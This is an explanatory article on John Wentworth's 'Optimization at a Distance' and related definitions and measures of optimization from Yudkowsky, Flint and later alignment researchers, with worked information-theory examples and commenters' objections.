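# "Optimization at a distance": John Wentworth's account of what optimizers do

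## How optimization was defined before 2022

Optimization at a distance is John Wentworth's account of what optimizers do. An optimizer is, loosely, anything that pushes the world toward some outcomes and away from others, such as a builder putting up a house or a program searching for the lowest point of a function. Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), posted the account on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in May 2022. He argues that the optimizers worth studying steer things far away from themselves, where "far" means that many layers of cause and effect lie in between. The account is part of a longer project to understand agency through abstraction, which he discussed the same month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). More recently, in the same project, *Natural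 Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gave conditions that guarantee one agent can translate its internal concepts into another's.

The 2022 post drew on three earlier definitions of optimization, one of them Wentworth's own, and took its model of the world from the theory of causal graphs.

### Causal graphs and bits

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas knob affects the gas level, the gas level and the igniter affect the flame, and the flame affects how cooked the meat is, if there is meat on the grill. The knob affects the meat only through the gas level and then the flame. Each of these is a layer, meaning a set of variables that all the influence must pass through. An arrow means that setting the cause to a new value can change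 the effect. For example, someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it sets the flame directly, which affects the meat but not the knob. The number of layers depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the gas level, the graph has an arrow directly from the knob to the flame.

The other borrowed material is information theory, for which Xu's *Technical notes on information theory* gives the standard formulas. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q, as Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). The always-heads coin diverges from the fair coin by one bit. The order matters, since the fair coin diverges from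 the always-heads coin by an infinite amount, because it lands tails half the time and the other coin never does. Mutual information is the number of bits of information one variable provides about another. A fair coin flip and an accurate report of it share one bit, while flips of two separate coins share none. Wentworth had already used these ideas in 2021 to study what information survives a long chain of layers, in a result he named the Telephone Theorem.

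### Yudkowsky's count of outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, put a number on optimization in the autumn of 2008. The recipe in Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) is to count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, by the optimizer's own ranking, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the negative logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

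Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the optimizer gets the second best. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is two bits. The best outcome would have scored three bits and the worst zero. Each further bit halves the size of the target, so an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target containing about one in a million of the possible outcomes.

Yudkowsky uses a Toyota Corolla as an example. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms make a car, and even rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner nearly always makes the car worse. A few arrangements would be faster or safer than the Corolla, so it isn't optimal. It is still heavily optimized, because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of possible designs that drive at all.

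The calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure over outcomes, as Yudkowsky (2008) spelled out in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure gives the chance of each outcome without an optimizer, and plain counting is the special case where all outcomes are equally likely. The score depends on the measure. If the best two of the eight outcomes would have come up half the time anyway, getting the second best scores one bit instead of the two bits that counting gives. The ordering is also limited because it doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. Under plain counting, the second-best outcome scores two bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or far worse.

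An observer can always invent a preference ordering that gives an outcome a high score. Any string of heads and tails from thirty coin flips scores 30 bits relative to an imagined mind that wanted exactly that string above all others. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that calling something an optimizer is useful only if stating its goals and its power shortens the description of what happens next. A wish for one particular string fails this test because stating it takes about as many bits as writing out the string. A coin that always comes up heads also fails, because "it always comes up heads" is already a complete and very short description, and adding that the coin wants heads only makes it longer. The chess computer Deep Blue passes because its opponent cannot predict its moves but can predict, with some confidence, that it will win.

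This safeguard has a drawback, which Yudkowsky acknowledges by calling the criterion epistemic. The criterion depends on what an observer can predict, so the same thing might count as an optimizer for one observer but not for another. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, for example, might have no use for the idea that the human has goals.

One reader also pointed out at the time that the score ignores effort, so exhaustive search usually comes out as the best optimizer. Yudkowsky treated effort as a separate question. He used "intelligence" to mean *efficient* optimization, which one would measure by dividing optimization power by the resources spent. Another commenter objected to reading a high score as evidence that an optimizer is present. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a ten-bit outcome is evidence against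 one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, so the number of bits cannot serve as evidence without some prior idea of how strong the suspected optimizer would be.

### Flint's optimizing systems

A harder problem is deciding which system to credit with an outcome. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, had criticized a family of definitions as too broad. On these definitions, as Filan puts it in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal fares better than it would with the system missing or randomly scrambled. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle, and a liver optimizes for its owner's bank balance, since a person without a working liver soon stops earning. Filan later noticed that the standard also excludes things that plainly are optimizers.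 A gardener who keeps a lawn short fails to meet it if a colleague stands ready to take over at any moment, because the lawn would be just as short without the gardener.

Alex Flint responded in *The ground of optimization* (2020) by defining something different, an *optimizing system*. This is a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad basin of starting states to a small set of target states, and keeps doing so despite perturbations along the way. It includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is being optimized.

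Flint's first example is a short Python program that computes the square root of two. The program starts with a guess x of 1 and repeatedly moves it a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² equals 2. If someone pauses the program halfway with a debugger, changes the guess and lets it continue, it still reaches the right answer. Most software would crash or return nonsense after such a change. But the basin of guesses that lead to the right answer is smaller than Flint allows. He lists every number the machine can store as a possible starting point, but a guess of −1 leads to *minus* the square root of two, and with his step size of 0.001, a guess of 30 swings further from zero at every step and never converges.

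A team of builders shut in a chamber with materials and a blueprint is an optimizing system of the same kind. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders put them back in the morning, and the house is only delayed. A table of rolling billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because moving one ball a few inches while they roll changes the arrangement in which they come to rest.

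Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The supposed target is the set of states with the water inside the bottle, and the system starts there, so it does not move from a larger set of states into a smaller one. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The person, the liver and the surrounding economy together do make up an optimizing system, whose target is a high bank balance, and the liver is essential to it. But for Flint, whether the liver itself does the optimizing is a question without an answer, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He advises readers to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about the whole system.

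A tree is the example that makes this attractive. It grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and if someone cuts it off at the base, it can sprout a new trunk. Yet no single part controls this growth. Even the DNA doesn't, because every cell has a copy, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA can do nothing without the machinery of the cell around it.

Giving up the question of which part of a system does the optimizing makes the definition less useful for studying components. Filan was asking whether the liver is an optimizer, and someone with that kind of question learns only that it may have no answer. The comparison with orbits also fits some systems better than others. Flint grades systems by their duality, the extent to which they divide into an engine and an object. A robot moving a vase scores high because it can cope with many changes to the vase, while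 a microscopic change to the robot can disable it or give it a new destination for the vase. Here the robot is the obvious answer to which part does the optimizing. Flint's duality scale comes close to giving that answer, but his definition doesn't use it.

A reviewer of Flint's essay on LessWrong thought the clause about perturbations was redundant, because a system pushed to another point inside the basin still heads for the target from there. This seems right as long as the pushes stop for long enough. Flint comes close to saying the same when he treats the bottle cap's failure to recover from a disturbance as a restatement of its failure to have a basin wider than its target. Robustness would then depend on how wide the basin is, and in which directions. The reviewer also thought the definition was too broad, since it fits a spreading infection or runaway climate warming as well as it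 fits an agent. On this view, agents differ in that they learn, which lets them steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one they are in. Wentworth's 2022 account does not include Flint's perturbation condition.

### Wentworth's description lengths

Wentworth (2021) published his own first definition in February of that year, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. Yudkowsky and Flint both describe optimization as squeezing many possible states into a few. Wentworth starts from this idea and takes the squeezing literally, as data compression.

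Compression works by giving short codes to common things. Morse code uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". If a model of the world gives outcome x the probability P(x), then the best code for that model uses −log₂ P(x) bits for x. When the world does not fit the model, its descriptions in that code are long. The usual way to shorten them is to find a better model, but Wentworth keeps the model fixed and lets the world change. The model describes the world the optimizer is trying to bring about, and optimizing means changing the actual world so that the model's code can describe it in fewer bits. He illustrates this with Flint's example of builders. If the model gives a high probability to there being a house, a finished house has a shorter description than a heap of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

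The result in the title is that this amounts to maximizing expected utility, the standard formal account of rational choice, in which every outcome x has a numerical value u(x) and the agent takes the action with the highest value on average. Given any such u, build a model whose probabilities are proportional to 2 raised to the power u:

P(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes

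The code length of x is then log₂ Z − u(x). Z doesn't depend on what the agent does, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, and the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. Conversely, a model P defines a utility function, u(x) = log₂ P(x). Each utility function corresponds to a family of models, because doubling every utility makes the probabilities more sharply peaked without changing the agent's choices.

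For example, there might be only two possible outcomes, a good one with utility 1 and a bad one with utility 0. Two raised to the power of each utility is 2 and 1, so the model gives the good outcome a probability of 2/3 and the bad one 1/3. Their code lengths are about 0.585 and 1.585 bits, and the one-bit difference equals the difference in utility. If an agent secures the good outcome with probability p, the expected description length of the world is 1.585 − p bits.

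That expected length splits into the entropy of the world as the agent leaves it, plus the KL divergence of that world from the model:

expected length = H(world) + KL(world ‖ model)

The order of the two distributions in the last term matters, and the post prints them the other way round, a slip that Leon Lang pointed out in a review under Wentworth's post. For the two outcomes above, the pieces come to:

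| Chance of the good outcome | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from the model (bits) | Expected length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.085 | 1.085 |
| 2/3 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

Wentworth describes a utility maximizer as trying to make the world look like a particular model. That description holds exactly when the entropy cannot change. In the last two rows, an agent that goes from a 2/3 chance of success to certainty moves the world *further* from the model, and does better only because the entropy falls by more than the divergence rises.

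Wentworth argues that one can always arrange this by adding variables to the description. Suppose the agent can choose between flipping a coin and rolling a die, which has more entropy. The description can instead include the results of both a flip and a roll, with the agent deciding only which result counts. The total entropy is then the same whichever the agent chooses, and the model can treat all values of the other result alike. Yudkowsky had described a physical version of this in 2008. Forcing a switch of unknown setting into the right position removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Optimization is possible because preferences cover some variables, such as the switch's position, and ignore others, such as the photon's state.

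Daniel Kokotajlo asked in the comments how a utility with no upper limit could match a description length that cannot fall below zero. Wentworth replied that the problem does not arise with finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many, Z may be infinite, and one then leaves it out and compares outcomes only by the difference in their description lengths, in bits. Those differences are enough to rank an agent's options, but there is no longer a proper probability distribution for the world to resemble.

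The commenter localdeity doubted that compression was the right idea. In localdeity's example, a world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so describing it takes 100 bits, and an agent hates a randomly chosen quarter of the states and likes the rest equally. If the agent succeeds completely, describing the world still takes 99.58 bits. The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky's measure also gives about 0.42 bits for reaching the favoured three quarters. An agent content with most possible outcomes has little optimizing to do, however strongly it dislikes the rest.

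A more serious gap is that the 2021 formula contains no optimizer. It has a world, some parameters that can change, a model of how the world depends on them, and a target model to match. Wentworth remarks that the parameters might drift in the right direction over time without any distinct part of the system adjusting them. The formula also sets no limit on what the target model may describe, so a rock counts as a perfect optimizer of its own behaviour if the model describes exactly what the rock does. Yudkowsky's score has the same weakness if the preference ordering can be chosen freely, and his test of economy fixes it only from an observer's standpoint. Flint's definition excludes the rock, because the rock stays in its state without having moved there from another, but he gives up on identifying which part of the world is the optimizer. Wentworth's May 2022 post, which directly follows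 the description-length result in his sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, returns to that question and begins its answer with the rock.

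## The 2022 post and the objections to it

In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), Wentworth points out that the usual model of an agent gives no reason to deny that a rock is an optimizer. The model takes a causal graph and separates the agent from its surroundings with a cut called the Cartesian boundary. Arrows out of the agent are its actions, and arrows into it are its observations. The agent's actions steer some of the variables in the graph toward particular values.

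Anyone can draw such a boundary around a rock. Everything that passes from the rock to its surroundings then counts as an action, and one can say that the rock is optimizing for whatever it does, or that it "wants" to do it.

The boundary is a problem even for real agents. A person's hair constantly bumps into air molecules, and each bump is an arrow across the boundary, though hardly anyone would call it an action or an observation. The boundary's proper location is also unclear. Drivers often identify with the car rather than their own bodies, and people who lose a limb stop identifying with it.

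### Counting only distant targets

Wentworth proposes counting only the optimization of things many layers away from the optimizer. For example, someone planning a party acts now to affect an event next week, and the layers can be snapshots of the universe at each moment in between. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, also optimizes at a distance, because its reward usually comes later and depends on its actions through a long path in the environment. No layers separate the rock from its supposed target, its own actions.

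Wentworth doesn't say how many layers are enough. On the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan pointed out that one can pack layers closely or loosely, so counting them doesn't give a distance. Wentworth agreed, and said that his mathematics only describes what happens as the number of layers goes to infinity.

Wentworth cares about distance for a practical reason. He said in the interview that people mostly don't care about something that optimizes only a one-centimetre cube around itself. In a comment on the post, Martín Soto asked about an agent whose goals concern only nearby things, and guessed that it would nearly always have to steer distant things to achieve them. Wentworth replied that he probably wouldn't care about an agent that really had no use for distant things, even as means. He is using distance here to judge which optimizers matter, which leaves open whether something that steers only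 nearby things is also an optimizer.

### The Telephone Theorem

The post relies on a result about what information can get through many layers. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compares the world to the game in which players whisper a message down a line. He takes a causal graph of low-level physics and draws a series of cuts through it, each enclosing all the earlier ones. The variables at each cut form a layer, and the successive layers are M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. Each later layer depends on M₀ only through the one before it.

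The argument tracks I(M₀; Mₙ), the mutual information between the original message and layer n. By the data processing inequality, passing the message through another layer can't increase this number. It can't fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit. Close to that limit, each further layer can remove only a tiny amount, so any remaining information must pass from layer to layer almost perfectly. The limit may be zero, in which case nothing gets through.

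Suppose the message is the result of a fair coin flip, and each player passes on the wrong result 10% of the time. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the flip, the fifth has 0.08, and the twentieth has about 0.0001. If the players made no errors, the full bit would arrive however long the line was. In the real game, the words usually get scrambled but the length of the message survives fairly well.

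The theorem also describes the form that surviving information takes. If two neighbouring layers contain exactly the same information about M₀, then some function of one layer always equals some function of the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

One can take fₙ(Mₙ) to be P(M₀ | Mₙ), the probabilities that an ideal observer of layer n would assign to each possible original message. Wentworth calls the equality a deterministic constraint. In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the positions and speeds of individual molecules, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same from one moment to the next.

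The equality needs to hold only in the limit, which leaves a loophole. Wentworth's example is someone who cuts two pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. Every cut adds a random error with a standard deviation of σ, but the number of pieces doubles each round, and their errors partly cancel in the average. After n rounds, the average length differs from the original length by an error with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. The average therefore carries information about the original string indefinitely.

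### Actions as what survives

In the 2022 post, Wentworth uses "the abstract summary" to mean the information that survives, and says it is typically small. He then redefines actions as the contents of the summary that flows from the agent to distant things, and observations as the contents of the summary that flows back.

This removes the bumping hairs, which affect distant things only through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. It also makes the boundary flexible, because when the same summary passes through many layers, it hardly matters which of them we call the boundary. A driver's decision to turn left passes through the hands, the steering wheel and the tyres, and it has the same effect on where the car is an hour later whether we count the agent as the driver alone or the driver plus the car. Moving the boundary to a completely different part of the world would still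 change which agent we are talking about.

A commenter called Pattern objected that very small things, such as viruses, can have big consequences. Wentworth agreed that physical size is an imperfect guide to which interactions matter. The new definition doesn't depend on size, so it also applies to viruses. It excludes interactions without lasting consequences but not unintended ones, so, oddly, unknowingly infecting a colleague counts as an action because the effects can last for weeks.

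A bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't show the summary is small. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out a formal proof of the theorem and criticized the way Wentworth uses it. They explain in an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that the theorem also applies to chains in which all the information survives forever. In a world like that, every bump of a hair would be an action. Wentworth replied under their post that intuitions from physics had led him for a while to treat deterministic constraints as practically implying small summaries, and that this is arguably false in general. Those intuitions are good for air molecules, so his own example holds up, but the general claim needs a further premise about how noisy the world is.

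The theorem also describes only an infinite series of layers. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a spinning gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, made a similar complaint the same month, and Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases. The restriction to infinite series is awkward for a theory of optimization, because most targets are only a finite distance away. For example, a party leaves hardly any trace after a few centuries, so sending the invitations wouldn't count as an action if the limit were taken literally.

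In a comment on *Distributed Decisions* (2022), one of Wentworth's follow-ups, Leon Lang raised the same worry about a house, which will eventually disappear along with every trace of its builders. Wentworth answered that he shared most of Lang's confusions and didn't yet know precisely what kind of distance a summary has to survive. The definition seems to need a middle range, far enough away that the bumping of molecules no longer matters but close enough that the party still does, and the theorem doesn't specify that range.

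Lang had two further criticisms of the theorem itself. The first was that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological". By definition, P(M₀ | Mₙ) contains everything that layer n reveals about M₀, and information obviously can't keep falling by the same amount if it can't go below zero. This is fair, though a simple result can still be useful. The second was that Lang saw no general method for finding the conserved quantities in a particular system, which is the hard part.

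The second objection was that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed and summarizes the layers far away from it, whereas Wentworth wants summaries of nearby things that are enough to predict distant ones. For optimization, he needs to know which features of the optimizer's own outputs matter far away. This gap seems easy to close along a single series of layers, because two outputs that have the same effect on one layer have the same effect on all later layers, so moving outward can only reduce the number of differences that matter. But different directions can give different summaries. Filan's example in AXRP was a house with one antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons* and another broadcasting the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the summary depends on the direction in which one draws the layers, which implies that an agent's "actions" depend on which target one has in mind.

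### Near and far optimization

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, had suggested to Wentworth a couple of years earlier that optimization far away might be important. Wentworth's first response was an objection from dynamic programming, a method for solving problems by working backward from the end. Suppose an agent chooses an action A to maximize the expected value of u(X), where X is something far away. Working backward through the layers gives a utility function over the action itself:

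u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here do(A) means that something sets the action to A, rather than an observer learning that it was A. If a good party is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and sending invitations raises the chance of a good party from 20% to 90%, then u′ is 0.9 for sending them and 0.2 for not sending them. A host who wants a good party therefore behaves exactly like one who just likes sending invitations, so the distance between the action and the goal might seem to add nothing.

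Wentworth answers in the 2022 post that the equivalence holds in only one direction. Optimizing something far away always amounts to optimizing something nearby, but the reverse need not hold. He gives no example of the reverse failing, but one is easy to construct. If the rock's outputs make no difference to X, then E[u(X) | do(A)] is the same for every A, whatever u is, so no preference about X can explain why the rock should "want" one output more than another.

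This deals only with things that have no distant effects. Wentworth acknowledged that he hadn't shown the condition to be non-trivial, meaning that some systems meet it and others don't, and he promised to do so in one of several posts over the following weeks. Neither of his two follow-ups, one about how optimization shrinks over distance and the other about decisions spread over many places, contains the proof. The closest thing is a remark in *Distributed Decisions* that a utility function over a particular part of the world later that day would not describe a rock well. No proof seems to have appeared since.

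A proof would have to cover harder cases than a stationary rock. A rock that rolls down a slope and starts an avalanche has large effects many layers away, and an observer could declare that the rock's target was the exact arrangement of snow that resulted. Requiring the target to be far away doesn't stop an observer from choosing it after the fact, which was already a problem for Yudkowsky's score and for Wentworth's 2021 formula.

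Wentworth's mental picture of an optimizer suggests that the avalanche lacks coordination. He imagines a phased array, a group of small antennas controlled together so that their waves add up to one strong beam. An optimizer likewise takes many small actions at different places and times, and their combined influence reaches a distant target. The party host sends invitations, orders food and cleans the house, all for the same evening. The pieces of string also preserve the original length this way, through an average of many noisy copies. The rock's collisions on the way down aren't coordinated like this, but Wentworth's definition doesn't include coordination.

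### Bacteria, rocks and robustness

A commenter called aysja doubted that agents always optimize distant things, since bacteria follow gradients of chemicals that are right next to them. In AXRP, Wentworth describes how *E. coli* tracks the sugar concentration as it swims. It keeps going if the concentration is rising, and if not, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Wentworth replied to aysja that things that persist over time, like bacteria and humans, optimize their own future state, which is far away from the decision they make now.

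By this reply, a rock would again count as an optimizer, because it persists and its state today has a strong and reliable effect on its state in a hundred years. Another commenter, ryan_b, recalled a story in which the mathematician John von Neumann said that atoms do excellently at evolution if the goal is to send information into the future, but couldn't find its source. Wentworth told a third commenter that a rock arguably optimizes itself but optimizes nothing *outside* itself, since a room with a rock thrown into it stays basically the same. But a bacterium's future state isn't outside the bacterium either. The more important difference seems to be that a bacterium can reach the sugar from many starting points and gets back on course if something pushes it away.

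Wentworth mentioned this kind of robustness when he answered aysja's other example, a rock wired up to a human who presses buttons depending on the rock's internal state. It is hard to say whether the optimizer is the human, the rock or both. Wentworth replied that the post "isn't meant to handle that question" and only lays out some necessary conditions. He added that it does not address robustness to changes in the environment, another necessary condition and the one that makes the rock look like it's not an optimizer. Summaries that describe optimization at a distance as steering things "robustly" or "despite perturbations" therefore add a condition that the post leaves out.

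That condition is central to Flint's definition, which lacks the separation between optimizer and target that Wentworth starts from. Flint's whole-system approach excludes the bottle cap, but distance alone doesn't, since putting a cap on a bottle today affects where the water is next month. Distance alone doesn't exclude the liver either, since a liver affects its owner's bank balance.

Wentworth's approach handles Flint's tree better, in which no single part controls the growth. One can draw the boundary around the whole tree and treat the same tree twenty years later as the target. The optimizer and target are then the same object at different times, so Wentworth's account requires layers between them, but they need not be separate objects.

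### Incompetence, feedback and a laser beam

Shimi liked the post but thought it assumed away one of the main difficulties. Telling a human from a rock is easy, but with little data on a system and little understanding of it, it is much harder to tell whether it is a dangerous agent or something that behaves like a chimp, because an incompetent agent can look as if it has no goals at all. Wentworth did not reply. The objection shows that the definition would be hard to use for detecting agents. It is weaker as an objection to the definition itself, which concerns what a system actually steers. An agent that tries to influence something distant and always fails isn't optimizing that thing, whatever is going on inside it.

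The commenter tailcalled objected that the phased array only transmits, whereas real agents act, see what happens and act again. Tailcalled considers these long chains of back-and-forth one of the harder parts of agency. Wentworth replied that one could extend the picture "pretty easily" to a combined transmitter and receiver, which was probably too optimistic. Less than two weeks later he published *Distributed Decisions*, which lets the optimizer and the target interact in both directions, but he admitted in its comments that he hadn't yet established what distinguishes an action from an observation. The agent and its environment may jointly determine parts of the summary, as when a buyer and a seller settle on a price, and those parts don't clearly flow in either direction.

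Lang's objection concerns the difference between information and steering. Lang read the post as equating optimization with having a lot of information at a distance, and tested that idea with the example of a laser that sends the text of the Bible into space and never hits anything. Lang leaned toward saying that the beam optimizes something, because it carries its content into its own future, but got no reply.

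The equation of steering with shared information has counterexamples in both directions. A transmitter that broadcasts random coin flips shares a lot of information with distant receivers, but it doesn't make any particular message more likely than the others. Builders who always put up exactly the same house steer the lumber very precisely, but they share no information with the result, because mutual information is zero when the result never varies. The laser does put distant light into one particular pattern out of a huge number, so Lang's answer is defensible, even if nothing else in the universe changes. Distinguishing steering from transmission requires comparing what happens far away with what would have happened without the optimizer, and the definition in the 2022 post includes no such comparison.

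## Measuring steering across distance, 2022 to 2024

Wentworth added that comparison in the first of his two follow-ups, which measures steering in bits at every layer between the optimizer and its target. He starts with a marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, after which the marble is equally likely to be in any of the four slots on the lower side. This halves the possibilities twice, so it counts as two bits of optimization. Wentworth's general definition is the KL divergence of the final distribution from the initial one, which is also two bits in this example.

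### Why distance can only lose bits

The calculation needs the actual distribution over the optimizer's direct outputs, M₀, and a reference distribution, which gives the chance of each output without the optimizer. Wentworth leaves the choice of reference open. For a trained neural network, it could be the distribution of outputs from a randomly initialized network. He assumes that only the optimizer differs between the two cases, so the rest of the world responds to any given output in the same way. The two distributions over M₀ therefore lead to two distributions over the first layer, M₁, then over M₂, and so on.

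Let D(Mₙ) be the KL divergence of the actual distribution of layer n from its reference distribution, which is the number of bits of optimization at that layer. The proof expands the divergence for two neighbouring layers together in two ways:

D(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = D(Mₙ) + D(Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ)

D(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = D(Mₙ₊₁) + D(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The last term in each line is the average divergence in one layer given the other. In the first line it is zero, because layer n+1 depends on layer n in the same way with or without the optimizer. In the second line it is at least zero, because KL divergence is never negative. So D(Mₙ₊₁) is at most D(Mₙ), which means the number of bits can't increase from one layer to the next.

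Suppose an optimizer always turns on a switch that would otherwise be equally likely to be on or off. That is one bit of optimization. Each later layer copies the previous layer's setting, with a 10% chance of error. The chance of "on" is then 90% after one copy, 82% after two and about 76% after three, and the optimization falls to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.20 bits. If every layer copied perfectly, the full bit would remain at any distance.

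The first listener in the whispering game also had 0.53 bits, because the mutual information in *The Telephone Theorem* is the average number of bits of optimization that a sender achieves by fixing the message, if the reference distribution determines how often the sender picks each message. But the two measures can differ for a particular optimizer. Against a reference of random signals, the transmitter that broadcasts coin flips scores zero bits of optimization. The builders who always put up the same house score highly, and so does Lang's laser, because random pulses of light would almost never spell out the Bible.

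Lang pointed out that the theorem is a known version of the second law of thermodynamics, which Cover and Thomas prove in their textbook on information theory. If the reference distribution is uniform at every layer, losing bits of optimization means gaining entropy. Wentworth replied that he had expected someone to have proved it already, but hadn't expected the proof to be in a book he owned.

Lang also thought the theorem needed another assumption, because some arrows in Wentworth's diagram run from later layers back to earlier ones. In Lang's extreme case, the outputs affect M₂ and M₂ affects M₁. With 10% errors, M₁ would have 0.32 bits and M₂ would have 0.53, so the number seems to rise. Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows shouldn't matter, since a chain with all its arrows reversed can still describe the same probabilities. That seems right, because the example fails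 for a different reason. The influence on M₂ doesn't pass through M₁, so M₁ isn't a layer between M₀ and M₂. The more serious restriction is that only the optimizer's outputs may differ, which excludes an optimizer that observes the world and then responds to it.

Another commenter suggested that one optimizer could make a later one more effective, so that the number of bits would grow along the way. In a version of the commenter's example, a system has 128 equally likely states, and a later process merges the first 64 in groups of four and the other 64 in pairs. An optimizer that first confines the system to the first 64 states applies one bit of optimization. This lowers the entropy of the final result by 1.5 bits, from 5.5 to 4. But the KL divergence of the final result from the reference is still one bit, so the theorem holds. The divergence measures only the first optimizer's contribution,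 and Wentworth said that he meant to leave out any optimization by the rest of the environment.

### The choice of reference distribution

One reader tried the theorem on an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second. An hour of play allows 36 million inputs, so the player can apply at most that many bits. Making an event certain takes at least −log₂ p bits, where p is its reference probability, so the reader concluded that a player can only bring about events that already had a chance of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000.

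This assumes that the inputs would otherwise be random. Another commenter objected that no game presses keys at random when the player walks away. If the reference is no input, then every keypress has a reference probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite, and the theorem sets no limit. The commenter also found the result trivial for random inputs, because if every sequence of inputs has a chance of at least p, then so does anything the best sequence brings about.

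That is fair for the game as described, but the theorem also applies to the layers in between. If a poor connection lets through only 1,000 of the inputs each second, the limit drops to 3.6 million bits, no matter how many keys the player presses.

A third reader suggested using a player who isn't trying to achieve anything as the reference, perhaps with a statistical model of typical inputs. Wentworth agreed with a comment that his work doesn't cover where the reference distribution comes from, and that this question resembles asking where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from. The theorem holds for any reference, but a number of bits means little unless the reference is stated.

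A different objection was that a few lines of code might start a superintelligence that optimizes the whole world, yet the sender would get credit for very little optimization. For example, 500 characters from a set of 64 amount to at most 3,000 bits compared with random typing. Wentworth accepted this, but replied that starting such a system is not the same as choosing its target. Choosing one target out of 1,024 equally likely ones would take another ten bits. So the bits limit how precisely an optimizer can select an outcome, but don't measure how important the outcome is.

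### Change and success

KL divergence also doesn't depend on whether a change is an improvement. If someone wants the marble on the left side of the box but always shakes it to the right, the KL divergence is still two bits. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem because it uses a preference ordering.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) compares several measures that include preferences. They start from a default distribution, which plays the same role as Wentworth's reference and the measure over outcomes in Yudkowsky's score.

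They also wanted a measure in which the second-best outcome counts for more if it is nearly as good as the best. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all of them or doubling them leaves the preferences unchanged. They therefore measured each utility relative to the worst outcome's, then calculated the share of the default average utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is −log₂ of that share.

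Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. An agent that secures one of them for certain gets these scores, in bits:

| Utility of the outcome secured | KL divergence from the default | Yudkowsky's measure | Utility-share measure | Description length saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | −6.33 |
| 9 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.93 | 3.67 |

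The utility-share measure doesn't do what MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the second best of three always scores zero, whether its utility is 9 or 1. They rejected the measure because of a different defect, also real, which is that it depends on outcomes that can't happen. They say that adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility makes the score arbitrarily low, but by their formula the score approaches Yudkowsky's. For instance, an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.93 to 1.58.

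The last column uses Wentworth's 2021 definition and counts the bits saved compared with the default. Each unit of utility is worth one bit, so doubling all the utilities doubles the score. The unit is arbitrary, and they concluded that the definition isn't a useful way to measure optimization power in bits.

Three months later, they listed six formal properties that a good measure should have. For example, the score should be zero when expected utility doesn't change, and it should rise whenever expected utility rises. They proved that any measure with all six properties is expected utility, shifted and rescaled.

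Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested a measure that drops one of the six requirements, that an action's score be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. His measure is the smallest KL divergence between the default and any distribution with at least as much expected utility as the agent achieved. Changes that don't help the agent therefore add nothing to the score, which fixes the problem with the marble on the wrong side. But the formula takes the divergence of the default *from* the new distribution, so an agent certain to get the best of the three outcomes scores infinity, whereas the opposite order would give 1.58 bits.

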